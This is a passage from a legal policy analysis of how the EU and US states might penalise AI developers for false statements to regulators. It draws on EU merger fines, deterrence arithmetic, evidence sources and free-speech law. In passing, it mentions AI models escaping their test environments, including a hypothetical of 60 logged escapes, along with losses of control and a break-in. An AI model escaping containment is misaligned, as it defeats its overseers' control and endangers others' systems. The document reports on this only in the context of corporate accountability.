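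An investigation of the incidents themselves could fail because the act exempts research and testing before a model is released. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, an approach that legal experts have questioned. A case about a false reply would partly avoid this problem. The companies could argue that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt research, but the Commission could answer that it needed accurate facts to decide whether the exemption applied.

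## How has the EU enforced the same wording in other laws?

The EU has no record yet of enforcing the AI Act's fines for false information, but it has enforced similar fines under its merger law. Companies planning a large merger need the European Commission's approval and must answer its questions first. Since 2004, the Merger Regulation has allowed the Commission to fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for "intentionally or negligently" supplying incorrect or misleading information. Article 101 of the AI Act has the same requirement of intent or negligence, so the merger cases are the best available guide to how the Commission may apply it.

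Before 2004 these fines were capped at €50,000 per infringement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information*. The Commission first used the 1% rule in 2017, when it fined Facebook.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook notified the Commission in August 2014 that it planned to buy WhatsApp, and said it would be unable to match the two services' user accounts reliably and automatically. According to the Advisory Committee on Mergers (2017), a body of national competition officials, Facebook repeated the claim on 23 September in reply to an information request sent five days earlier. The Commission approved the deal on 3 October.

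In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, according to its *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). It sent Facebook formal charges in December 2016 and announced the fine in May 2017, more than two and a half years after the false statements but only nine months after WhatsApp's announcement.

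Facebook said it had acted in good faith, according to BusinessLIVE's *European Commission imposes biggest penalty for Facebook breach* (2017). The Commission called the breach "at least negligent" and did not decide whether Facebook had meant to deceive it. The false statements had not affected the Commission's approval of the deal, because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if matching were possible. It fined Facebook anyway, but took into account that the company had admitted the breach and given up its rights to see the case file and have a hearing.

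Daily Research News put Facebook's turnover at $27.6 billion, so the maximum fine, 1% of turnover, was $276 million. The actual fine was worth about $120 million at the time, or 43% of the maximum.

### General Electric's missing turbine

General Electric (GE) notified the Commission on 11 January 2017 that it wanted to buy LM Wind, the only independent maker of wind turbine blades. The Commission needed to know whether GE might cut off blade supplies to competing turbine makers, which depended partly on GE's own plans for offshore turbines. GE wrote that it had nothing in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model, but it had been offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine since December.

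One of those customers exposed the false statement nine days later when it wrote to the Commission expressing confidence in GE's plans, apparently without knowing what GE had told officials. The Commission then asked GE for its internal documents and received more than 350. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) describes them as showing that work on the turbine had continued through the autumn of 2016. GE had told officials that a proposal for the project was rejected that September, but the project's schedule had not changed.

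GE called its errors "minor inaccuracies" and argued that it had mentioned the project several times, so the Commission should have asked more questions if it was in doubt. The Commission replied that it had asked repeatedly and that GE was responsible for filling in its own form correctly, and it found GE negligent.

GE withdrew the form on 2 February, a day after the Commission warned it of a possible investigation, and filed a corrected one 11 days later. The Commission approved the deal in March. It gave GE no credit for the correction, because the infringement was complete when GE submitted the first form. GE declined to cooperate in return for a reduced fine, and the case lasted until April 2019, two years and three months after the false statement. The €52 million fine was about 5% of the maximum, which was 1% of GE's €103 billion turnover.

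### Sigma-Aldrich's bottle cap

The third case came closest to a finding of deliberate deception. The German company Merck wanted to buy Sigma-Aldrich, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals. To get approval, the companies agreed in June 2015 to sell most of Sigma-Aldrich's European business in solvents and inorganic chemicals. The Commission asked which research projects and agreements were connected to that business.

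In two replies to the Commission and a form describing the planned sale, Sigma-Aldrich left out iCap, a new closure for chemical bottles that it was developing with the equipment maker Metrohm. An executive identified iCap as relevant in less than two hours, but the company decided during a call on 5 June not to disclose it.

Honeywell bought the business and later learned about iCap. The trustee monitoring the sale told the Commission in February 2016. Investigators then found a July 2015 email in which a Sigma-Aldrich employee wrote of the negotiations, "we always tried to keep R&D out and were successful doing so." Another email advised colleagues to do nothing visible with iCap for at least six months, while Honeywell could still ask for more assets.

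Sigma-Aldrich argued that iCap was a minor packaging project and that the company had decided in good faith not to mention it. The European Commission rejected both arguments in *Case M.8181* (2021) and treated the infringements as intentional, although the formal ruling says "intentionally or at least negligently." That wording protects the fine if a court later finds the evidence of intent too weak. If the Commission had known about iCap, it would have required the companies to include it in the sale.

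The Commission imposed the €7.5 million fine in May 2021, nearly six years after the false replies. It had also charged Merck in 2017 but dropped those charges in 2020, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for providing misleading information during Merck takeover*. Sigma-Aldrich's most recent turnover is confidential, but the fine was about 36% of the maximum based on its 2014 turnover of €2.1 billion.

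### KKR and the digital laws

In July 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether the investment firm KKR had given it incorrect or misleading information about another deal, the purchase of Telecom Italia's fixed-line network. The Commission had approved that purchase without conditions in May 2024. Opening an investigation does not mean that KKR broke the rules.

Two newer EU laws are closer to the AI Act in subject and wording. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act regulates how the largest technology companies treat competitors and users. Both let the Commission impose fines of up to 1% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. By the end of 2025 the Commission had announced fines under both laws, but none for false information. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act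 for how they treated app developers and users. It fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks.

In April 2024 the Commission threatened to fine TikTok under the 1% rule if the company did not hand over a risk assessment of its TikTok Lite app. That dispute was about a missing document, so it is little evidence of how the Commission would prove that an answer was false.

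The lack of fines is weak evidence that these provisions do not work, because the main duties under the two laws began only in 2023 and 2024, and Facebook's false statements went unpunished for more than two and a half years. The lack of fines does suggest that the Commission would rather spend its staff's time on the underlying conduct. The AI Office may make the same choice, especially while its team is small.

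### What the merger cases suggest for AI companies

A developer would probably find it hard to defend a false answer as an honest mistake. In the merger cases, the Commission asks whether the company could have been unaware that its information was wrong, and it expects large companies with experienced lawyers to check carefully. Hiring outside counsel did not help GE, and when Sigma-Aldrich cited legal advice it had received, the Commission answered that bad advice does not excuse an infringement.

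Developers should be especially careful about reading questions narrowly. Sigma-Aldrich said it had distinguished between research on products and research on packaging, but it never told the Commission about that distinction. Suppose the AI Office asks a developer how many times its models left their test environment. The developer counts only escapes that damaged someone else's system and answers "four," although its logs record 60 escapes. That answer looks much like Sigma-Aldrich's unless the developer explains how it counted, so that the office can ask about the other 56. The EU's General Court has held that a company unsure of its duties in a merger should contact the Commission, and it would be sensible for a developer unsure of its duties to contact the AI Office.

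The developer also could not escape a fine just by showing that the true number would not have changed the AI Office's decision. But the information would probably have to be relevant. The Commission explained at length why the turbine and iCap mattered to its assessments, and a company fined over a trivial error would have a good argument that the fine was disproportionate.

The Commission gave internal records more weight than later explanations. Merck and Sigma-Aldrich submitted statements from 63 witnesses, but the Commission preferred emails that employees had written before they knew of any investigation. It got GE's documents by asking for them, without a raid. That is encouraging for the AI Office, which has no express power to search model providers' offices. Getting documents can still be slow. Merck and Sigma-Aldrich at first claimed that legal privilege fully or partly protected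 43,000 documents, and eventually cut that to 7,980.

### Why AI cases could be harder to prove

GE's letters to customers were enough to establish whether it had a larger turbine in development. That kind of evidence couldn't establish whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, because experts can disagree about what the same tests show.

The Facebook case is the closest to a dispute about AI, because Facebook's false claim concerned what its technology could do. The Commission could disprove the claim because Facebook staff had known at the time that matching was possible. It could build a similar case against a developer that told the AI Office its model lacked a dangerous ability after its engineers had seen the model demonstrate that ability. This would be much harder if the engineers disagreed about what they had seen.

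The AI Act's penalty for incomplete information lets the Commission avoid some of these disagreements. In the Sigma-Aldrich case, the Commission accepted that, under the merger provisions it was using, an omission was an infringement only if it made the reply misleading. Under the AI Act, if the office asks for all tests of a certain ability and the developer sends four reassuring results but leaves out two alarming ones, the reply is incomplete whichever results are right.

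An AI company could also argue that the merger standard is too strict for it. The Commission justified that standard partly by the short deadlines for reviewing mergers, which force it to trust what companies tell it. The AI Office usually has more time to check an answer and can test the model itself. But the Commission's other main reason does apply to AI. It held GE and Sigma-Aldrich to a high standard because outsiders can usually learn about secret research projects only from the company, and the same is true of a developer's unpublished safety tests.

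### How large might a fine be?

Suppose an AI company with €20 billion in annual turnover negligently gives EU officials false information. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be €200 million for an AI system and €600 million for a general-purpose model. The table applies to these maximums the percentage of the maximum fine that was imposed in each merger case.

| Merger case | Share of the maximum | Fine for a false answer about a system | Fine for a false answer about a model |
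|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 43% | €86 million | €258 million |
| Sigma-Aldrich | 36% | €72 million | €216 million |
| GE | 5% | €10 million | €30 million |

The Facebook figures are probably too high for a single false answer, because Facebook's fine covered two infringements. Half of that fine would correspond to €43 million for a system or €129 million for a model. But Facebook cooperated, and a company that fought the case might pay more.

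The calculation also assumes that the Commission would set fines in proportion to the maximum. If it used the same percentage of turnover that Facebook paid, about 0.43%, the fine would be €86 million for either kind of answer. The Commission told Sigma-Aldrich that its earlier fines do not bind it, so it could use either method or a different one.

GE's low percentage probably reflects the company's size. GE argued that the fine should take account of the deal's value and the small share of its turnover that came from the business concerned, and the Commission said it had considered this. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, could make a similar argument about a false answer concerning one of its models, but a company that earns nearly all its money from AI models could not.

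## Would a developer that misled an authority expect to be caught and to pay?

Under the state laws, a large developer that considered only the official penalty would often decide that a useful lie was worth the risk. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the company pays only if officials learn of the falsehood, prove it and win in court. Lost contracts and investors' suits could cost much more, but they also depend on someone discovering the falsehood.

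### Weighing the penalty against the gain

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 compared an offender's gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Let *G* be the extra profit a developer makes by lying instead of telling the truth, *p* the probability that it ends up paying a penalty, and *F* the size of that penalty. A developer that cares only about its average profit has a reason to lie if

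*G* > *p* × *F*

The probability *p* is the chance that officials discover the falsehood multiplied by the chance that they then win a case. If the first is 1 in 4 and the second is 2 in 5, *p* is 1 in 10. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of lying is $100,000.

A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $100,000 in an hour and 45 minutes. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and it is probably higher now. At $20 billion a year, it takes in $100,000 in less than three minutes and the full $1 million in 26 minutes.

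Revenue only gives a sense of scale, because the relevant figure is the gain from the particular lie. Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside test that would delay a new model by two weeks. The developer skips the test and announces that it followed its framework. If the model brings in 10% of the company's revenue, 40% of the model's revenue is profit, and the company would never recover sales lost to a delay, skipping the test gains about $770,000 for the $500 million developer and $31 million for the $20 billion developer.

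One maximum penalty would deter the smaller company only if the company thought its chance of paying was above 77%. The same penalty could not deter the larger company even if punishment were certain, because the gain is 31 times the penalty. Charging the skipped test as a second violation would double the maximum, which would halve the threshold for the smaller company but still fall far short of the larger company's gain.

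### Adding violations and private losses

If the developer repeated the false claim in 20 places and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $20 million and the expected penalty $2 million. That would be enough to deter the smaller company. The larger one would break even only if a court found more than 300 violations and imposed the maximum for each, which seems very unlikely.

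Private losses can be much larger than the penalty, and they don't require the state to win a case. Let *q* be the probability that the falsehood becomes public, and *L* what the company then loses through canceled contracts, investor lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The total expected cost is *p* × *F* + *q* × *L*. The last row below assumes that *q* is 1 in 4 and that *L* is 1% of annual revenue.

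| | $500 million developer | $20 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test and hiding it | $0.77 million | $31 million |
| Expected penalty for one violation | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected penalty for 20 violations | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected penalty for one violation plus private losses | $1.35 million | $50.1 million |

On these invented figures, both companies would now expect to lose money by lying, but the state's penalty makes up only 0.2% of the larger company's expected cost. That company would again expect to gain from lying if its private losses were below about $122 million, or 0.6% of revenue.

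Private losses are hard to predict. A bank that chose a model for its safety record might cancel its contract, while most people who use a chatbot for homework probably wouldn't notice. But if an honest report of a dangerous test result would have driven customers away, the developer avoids that loss by lying, which increases *G*.

The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date may gain from a lie that the company later pays for, and SB 53 does not penalize the executive. But some executives would refuse to lie regardless of the expected gain, and others would fear an official finding of dishonesty far more than a $1 million penalty.

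In the EU, the official penalty could be enough to deter a developer on its own. A developer with €20 billion in turnover and a 1-in-10 chance of receiving the maximum fine for misleading the AI Office about a model would face an expected fine of €60 million.

### Where would proof come from?

A higher chance of detection raises both parts of what a developer can expect to lose, so the sources of evidence matter more than the exact penalty. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes Governor Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough." ARI's complaint about verification is largely right for California, where officials have several ways to obtain evidence but no routine check from which they would learn when to look for it.

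#### Subpoenas and retained documents

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's supreme court held that such a demand must concern a matter the agency may investigate, not be too indefinite, and seek reasonably relevant information. The Attorney General does not have to show first that a violation probably occurred. New York's Attorney General can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.

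Subpoenas are the best way to get test logs, drafts and internal messages, but they produce only records that exist. If staff discussed a bad result only in a meeting, there may be nothing to hand over. A company may also have deleted old logs on a routine schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. A developer might claim legal privilege over a test review that its lawyers supervised. Subpoenas can also be slow. Nearly seven weeks after Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI, he alleged in court that the company had not substantially complied.

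The Attorney General can also subpoena the unredacted documents that developers must keep, but a company planning to deceive would do better to omit a result than to redact it.

#### Confidential filings

Officials could check what a developer tells the public against its confidential filings with California's Office of Emergency Services. This would expose a lie only if the developer told the government the truth and the public something else. If it told both the same lie, the two accounts would match. The filings on internal use are also only summaries, so they may leave out the relevant test.

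Outsiders cannot see the filings. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year from 1 January 2027. This may show how often developers report problems, but it won't identify a company whose public claims conflict with its reports. The law also provides a channel for the public to report incidents. A hacked company could report an attack that the developer had played down, although the company would usually know little about what the developer knew.

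#### Employees

An employee can tell officials that a statement is false and where to find the proof. This becomes more likely as more employees know about the falsehood. If ten employees know that a published claim is false and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 26%. With 50 employees, it is 78%. Inventing a whole testing program would therefore be riskier for a developer than leaving out one result that three people have seen.

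In practice, employees' chances of speaking up aren't independent, since colleagues influence each other, and many have good reasons to stay quiet. They may own shares in the company, hope to work for a competitor, or doubt that the law protects them. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the late amendments to SB 53 made that doubt more reasonable.

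An employee's tip is seldom enough to win a case, so the Attorney General would still need the developer's records. An engineer may know that a test failed but not whether the team repeated it successfully a week later, or what the chief executive had read before speaking. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from covered employees, which should give a first indication of how often they come forward.

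#### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have tested the model themselves, so they can contradict a developer's account of those tests and their results. The Attorney General can subpoena them as well as the developer. Their evidence is less useful for showing what executives believed, and their results apply only to the version of the model and the tools the developer gave them.

The larger problem is that, outside Illinois, developers choose whether to hire third-party auditors, as *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out for New York. Industry heavily influenced the negotiations in which New York dropped its audit requirement, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

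An evaluator may also have signed a confidentiality agreement. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept evaluators embedded in the company, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

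Embedding evaluators within a developer would probably raise the chance of detection more than an occasional audit would, because an evaluator who attends the safety meetings can tell when a test never happened. But embedded evaluators could also more easily grow close to the people they are supposed to check. Standards on who pays the evaluators and whether they may report directly to the state would therefore matter as much as their access.

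#### Comparing a company's own documents

Anyone can easily compare one version of a framework or system card with the next. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from a similar comparison, between the release and the framework OpenAI had already published. Competitors and journalists who make these comparisons may notice that a developer dropped a test, or redefined a danger threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

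A change in wording is a reason to ask questions, but it proves little. A developer may drop a test because every new model passes it, or raise a threshold because the old one was badly designed. SB 53 requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework, and readers can check that justification, but it does not require the developer to explain why this year's system card omits a test that last year's included.

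### How much can the current system verify?

The Carnegie Endowment and the American Enterprise Institute both support the transparency approach, but Carnegie's report gives more attention to what officials must be able to verify. Ziosi concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

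SB 53 requires developers to make claims that someone could check, but it doesn't require any agency to check them. The American Enterprise Institute says one strength of mandated transparency is that it holds developers to safety commitments. This is true in law, but in practice it depends on someone outside the company being able to tell when the company has broken one.

For now, the most likely route to a penalty starts with an employee or a suspicious reader and then requires a subpoena, and either stage can fail. A 1-in-4 chance of discovery may be too high an estimate for an omission known to a few loyal staff, and too low for a false claim that a hacked company can contradict.

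### Who would do the work?

California's governor proposed giving the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, eight positions and $2.2 million to implement SB 53 in the 2026–27 budget year, and $2.1 million a year after that. The Office of Emergency Services would get two positions and $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The committee recorded that a Senate subcommittee approved both items in May by two votes to one.

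In the same budget, the department asked for $1.1 million to pay for two lawyers, a legal secretary and consultants to pursue illegal online gambling. It expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people working only on lawsuits might manage three to five cases at once. Cases against frontier developers are likely to need more people per case. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, though nothing suggests that they hold the SB 53 positions.

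Technical work adds to the cost. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and that OpenAI paid the bill. Albergotti cites the figure while questioning more broadly whether AI oversight is affordable. If California had to buy the same analysis itself, one incident would use up 18% of the department's annual SB 53 money, and the state might recover only $1 million if it proved a single violation. But the state would not need to analyze a model in every case. For example, it could check whether an outside laboratory ran a promised test by exchanging a few emails and looking at an invoice.

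The California Senate Budget Committee says the two positions at the Office of Emergency Services are for setting up ways to submit incident reports and confidential summaries. That work mainly involves receiving documents, and two people would struggle to also investigate whether the documents are true. However, the office has gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works there.

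Competing priorities inside the Department of Justice may be a bigger constraint than money. The department has more than 6,000 positions and could assign extra lawyers to an important case. But it expected to spend $34 million in 2025–26 on disputes with the federal government, over 15 times its SB 53 allocation. In February, Bonta told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He described concerns about chatbots having sexual conversations with young people and explaining how to commit suicide. These harms have identifiable victims, whereas a false statement about catastrophic risk may have none, so officials will be under less pressure to pursue it.

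Budget rules also give California's department a reason to prefer the Unfair Competition Law. Penalties under that law go into a fund that pays for the department's consumer-protection work, while SB 53's penalty section directs no money to the department. The budget documents projected that the fund would fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, partly because the state had borrowed from it.

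Illinois, like New York, will reduce this dependence on the general budget by charging large developers for the cost of administering its law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). That money may not pay for enough investigators, and the offices in New York and the EU have both started small.

### Do the rules teach companies to say less?

Critics worry that the bans discourage honest statements as well as lies. An executive who thinks the next model could be very dangerous gains little for the company by saying so on a podcast. Any statement about the danger creates some legal risk, so lawyers are likely to advise silence.

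The main reply is that large developers cannot stay silent in the reports the laws require, where leaving out information may bring a penalty. This reply is strong for system cards, but it does not cover warnings given between releases or small frontier developers, which do not have to publish risk summaries. Even in required documents, a company can write so vaguely that readers learn almost nothing.

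Before these laws existed, companies already had commercial reasons to avoid frightening their customers, so it is harder to attribute their silence to the bans. The bans could still change some decisions by adding another reason to stay quiet.

The deterrence calculation gives a sense of how large the extra reason might be. Suppose an honest, careful statement carries a 1-in-100 chance of a mistaken $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, a tenth of the $100,000 in the earlier example, and the good-faith exception should make a mistaken penalty rarer still. It is therefore difficult to argue that the penalty is both too small to deter lies and large enough to keep honest developers from speaking. The worry is stronger when it concerns the cost of an investigation and the use of the statement in investors' lawsuits. Much of that exposure comes from older laws and would remain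 if the state legislatures repealed the bans.

Events in 2026 offer only hints about which effect is stronger. OpenAI explained its reading of the autonomy condition in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, so legal duties did not stop it from discussing an awkward question. It may have written more because it expected a challenge. California's allegation that OpenAI left most of its losses of control undisclosed suggests the opposite, but embarrassment could explain that silence as well as fear of the bans could. Neither example shows what the company would have said without SB 53.

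A better test would compare each developer's system cards from before and after January 2026. More cautious wording would be a good result if developers were claiming only what their evidence supports. It would be more worrying if they stopped giving numerical results, naming outside testers or describing failed safeguards. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the models, because as models gain dangerous abilities, developers have more to report and also more reason to hide it.

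## Could the state provisions be struck down or overridden?

Developers could challenge the state bans on false statements by arguing that the bans violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech or that federal law overrides them. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have tried either argument against the bans in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. The First Amendment is the more immediate problem for the states, because the first developer to face a penalty can raise it as a defense without waiting for Congress to act.

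### The free-speech argument against the bans

A challenger would first argue that the bans cover a subject of public controversy, since scientists, legislators and the companies themselves disagree about whether AI could cause mass deaths. Courts give speech on such subjects their strongest protection. When a law restricts speech because of its subject, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and states rarely succeed.

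The challenger would then argue that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military, and the federal Stolen Valor Act made his lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held the act unconstitutional. The leading opinion found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. Earlier cases that allowed punishment had involved fraud, defamation or another legally recognized harm, whereas this act "targets falsity and nothing more," according to the Court's official summary.

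The state bans resemble the Stolen Valor Act in some respects. An Attorney General does not have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, that anyone relied on it or that the developer gained from it. In 2013, Congress replaced the act with one that covered only lies told to obtain money, property or other tangible benefits, as Hudson notes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. But only four justices joined the leading opinion in *Alvarez*. Two more agreed with the result but applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower law might be valid. The state bans have a materiality requirement, which is one way to narrow a law.

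The argument's last step is that the state may not decide which side of a scientific dispute is right. An Attorney General is an elected politician, and a developer with an unpopular view of AI risk might face an investigation for expressing it. Courts have taken this danger seriously in election cases. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false campaign statements, although it covered only knowing or reckless falsehoods. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal judge John Mendez ruled similarly on a California law against deceptive election content, which applied only to people who acted with malice. The AI bans require less fault than either law, but they cover companies' statements about their own products and practices rather than citizens' statements about candidates.

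### The states' reply

The states would argue that their bans fall within long-accepted fraud law. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers for a veterans' charity kept 85% of the donations and allegedly led donors to believe that a much larger share went to veterans. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed Illinois to sue them for fraud.

*Madigan* gives the states only limited support. The Court was reassured that Illinois had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knowingly made a false statement of material fact, intended to mislead donors and succeeded in doing so. Of these requirements, the AI bans clearly include only falsity and materiality.

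States could defend these provisions under the law on commercial speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980), misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, and regulators do not generally have to prove intent. A state can stop a company from making a sincere but false claim about its vitamin pills, and it can probably do the same for a claim about an AI model. Much therefore depends on whether a developer's statement counts as commercial speech. California's highest court interpreted the term broadly in *Kasky v. Nike*, a case about Nike's statements on factory conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without resolving it.

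The good-faith exception also helps the states, because it protects a developer that honestly takes a defensible side in a scientific dispute. But it could create a constitutional problem if developers must prove they qualify. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California had required people who claimed a tax exemption to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement, reasoning that people who must prove their speech is lawful will hold back some lawful speech.

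A judge could solve that problem by making the Attorney General prove that a statement was unreasonable or made in bad faith, at least when the statement isn't commercial. If that were not enough, the judge might require proof of knowledge or recklessness, which would bring the ban close to the first version of New York's law. Either reading would save the ban but make it harder to enforce.

### A system card and an interview

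Suppose a developer's system card contains two false or doubtful sentences: "An outside laboratory tested this model for three weeks" and "We consider the remaining risk acceptable."

The card is probably commercial speech, at least in part. Courts traditionally ask whether a statement is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. The card describes one product, and customers use it to choose between models. But it isn't an ordinary advertisement, and the law requires large developers to publish much of it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, addressed this difficulty in *Stolfi*, a 2025 case about drug companies. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) explains, the court held that speech can count as commercial when it informs people about an actual or potential transaction, even if it fits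 the traditional test poorly.

If the laboratory had only two days, the first sentence is a false factual claim about a product, and the First Amendment is unlikely to protect it. The second sentence is a judgment. As under *Omnicare*, the state could safely penalize it if the developer did not believe it, but would risk losing a First Amendment challenge if it argued only that other experts considered the risk too high.

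Suppose the chief executive tells a journalist, "Congress shouldn't regulate us, because the danger is science fiction," and adds, "Our newest model failed every weapons test we gave it." The first remark is political opinion, and an Attorney General who sought a penalty for it would almost certainly lose. The second describes a product and could be commercial speech. The developer would argue that the two remarks are inseparable because the executive cited the tests to make a political point. The Supreme Court has given full protection to commercial speech that is inextricably intertwined with protected speech. The state could answer that the executive was free to oppose regulation without misreporting the tests.

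The bans are easiest to defend when a developer lies in a confidential filing to officials. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code already punishes knowing lies to the federal government. In *Alvarez*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not question that law, but held that the law did not justify punishing false statements made to anyone in any context.

Because many applications of the bans look valid, a court is more likely to limit them than to strike them down. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that someone who challenges a whole law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A developer would have a better chance of defeating a penalty for a single statement.

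### The duties to publish are more exposed

The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports compel developers to speak, whereas the bans on false and misleading statements restrict what they may say. Courts assess compelled speech under separate rules, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes as three levels of review.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
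|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial speech that is factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

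Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, but courts have become less willing to apply it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers publish notices about their services, because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" subject. The Ninth Circuit has since treated scientific disagreement as controversy too. It blocked mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate but upheld a city's notice about cell phone radiation.

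In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that a company's opinions on those subjects do not become commercial speech just because they appear in its policy, according to an extract in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, on Eric Goldman's blog. A developer could make the same argument about its opinions on catastrophe. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the judges suggested a state could require companies to disclose policies they already had. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so the resulting framework looks more like a company policy than an answer to the state's questions.

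Another Ninth Circuit case is harder to distinguish. The court blocked a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. It reasoned that the law forced companies to give opinions about harmful content. SB 53 also requires a company to assess risks and explain how it addresses them, though catastrophic risk involves weapons and cyberattacks rather than other people's lawful speech.

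#### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from predictions in a case about two climate disclosure laws. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups had sued to block the laws, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*.

The Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked a duty to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, which companies would often have to estimate, and a separate duty to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw the risk reports as predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject,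 and applied strict scrutiny.

If judges apply the same distinction to SB 53, they could uphold only part of its transparency report requirement. The release date, the role of outside evaluators and test scores are facts, but a summary of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe looks more like a climate-risk report. California could reply that SB 53 requires developers to summarize assessments they have already made of their own products, while the climate law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. That reply is reasonable, but the risk summaries are probably the part of the act most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

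California also argued that the climate laws would prevent misleading speech, but the judges found no evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. To defend SB 53's disclosure duties on the same ground, the state would want evidence that AI developers have made misleading safety claims. It will have some if it proves its allegations against OpenAI. The state needs less evidence to defend the bans on false or misleading statements, because they apply only when a developer has made one.

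The climate ruling decided only whether the challengers were likely to win, so both laws return to the trial court. One question there is whether the valid emissions duties can stand without the invalid one. A similar question could arise under SB 53 if a court struck down the risk summary requirement. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could stand without that requirement, but a developer could then stay silent about an alarming result.

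#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The closest AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data that cover 12 topics. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law was unconstitutional because it compelled speech, took the company's trade secrets and was too vague.

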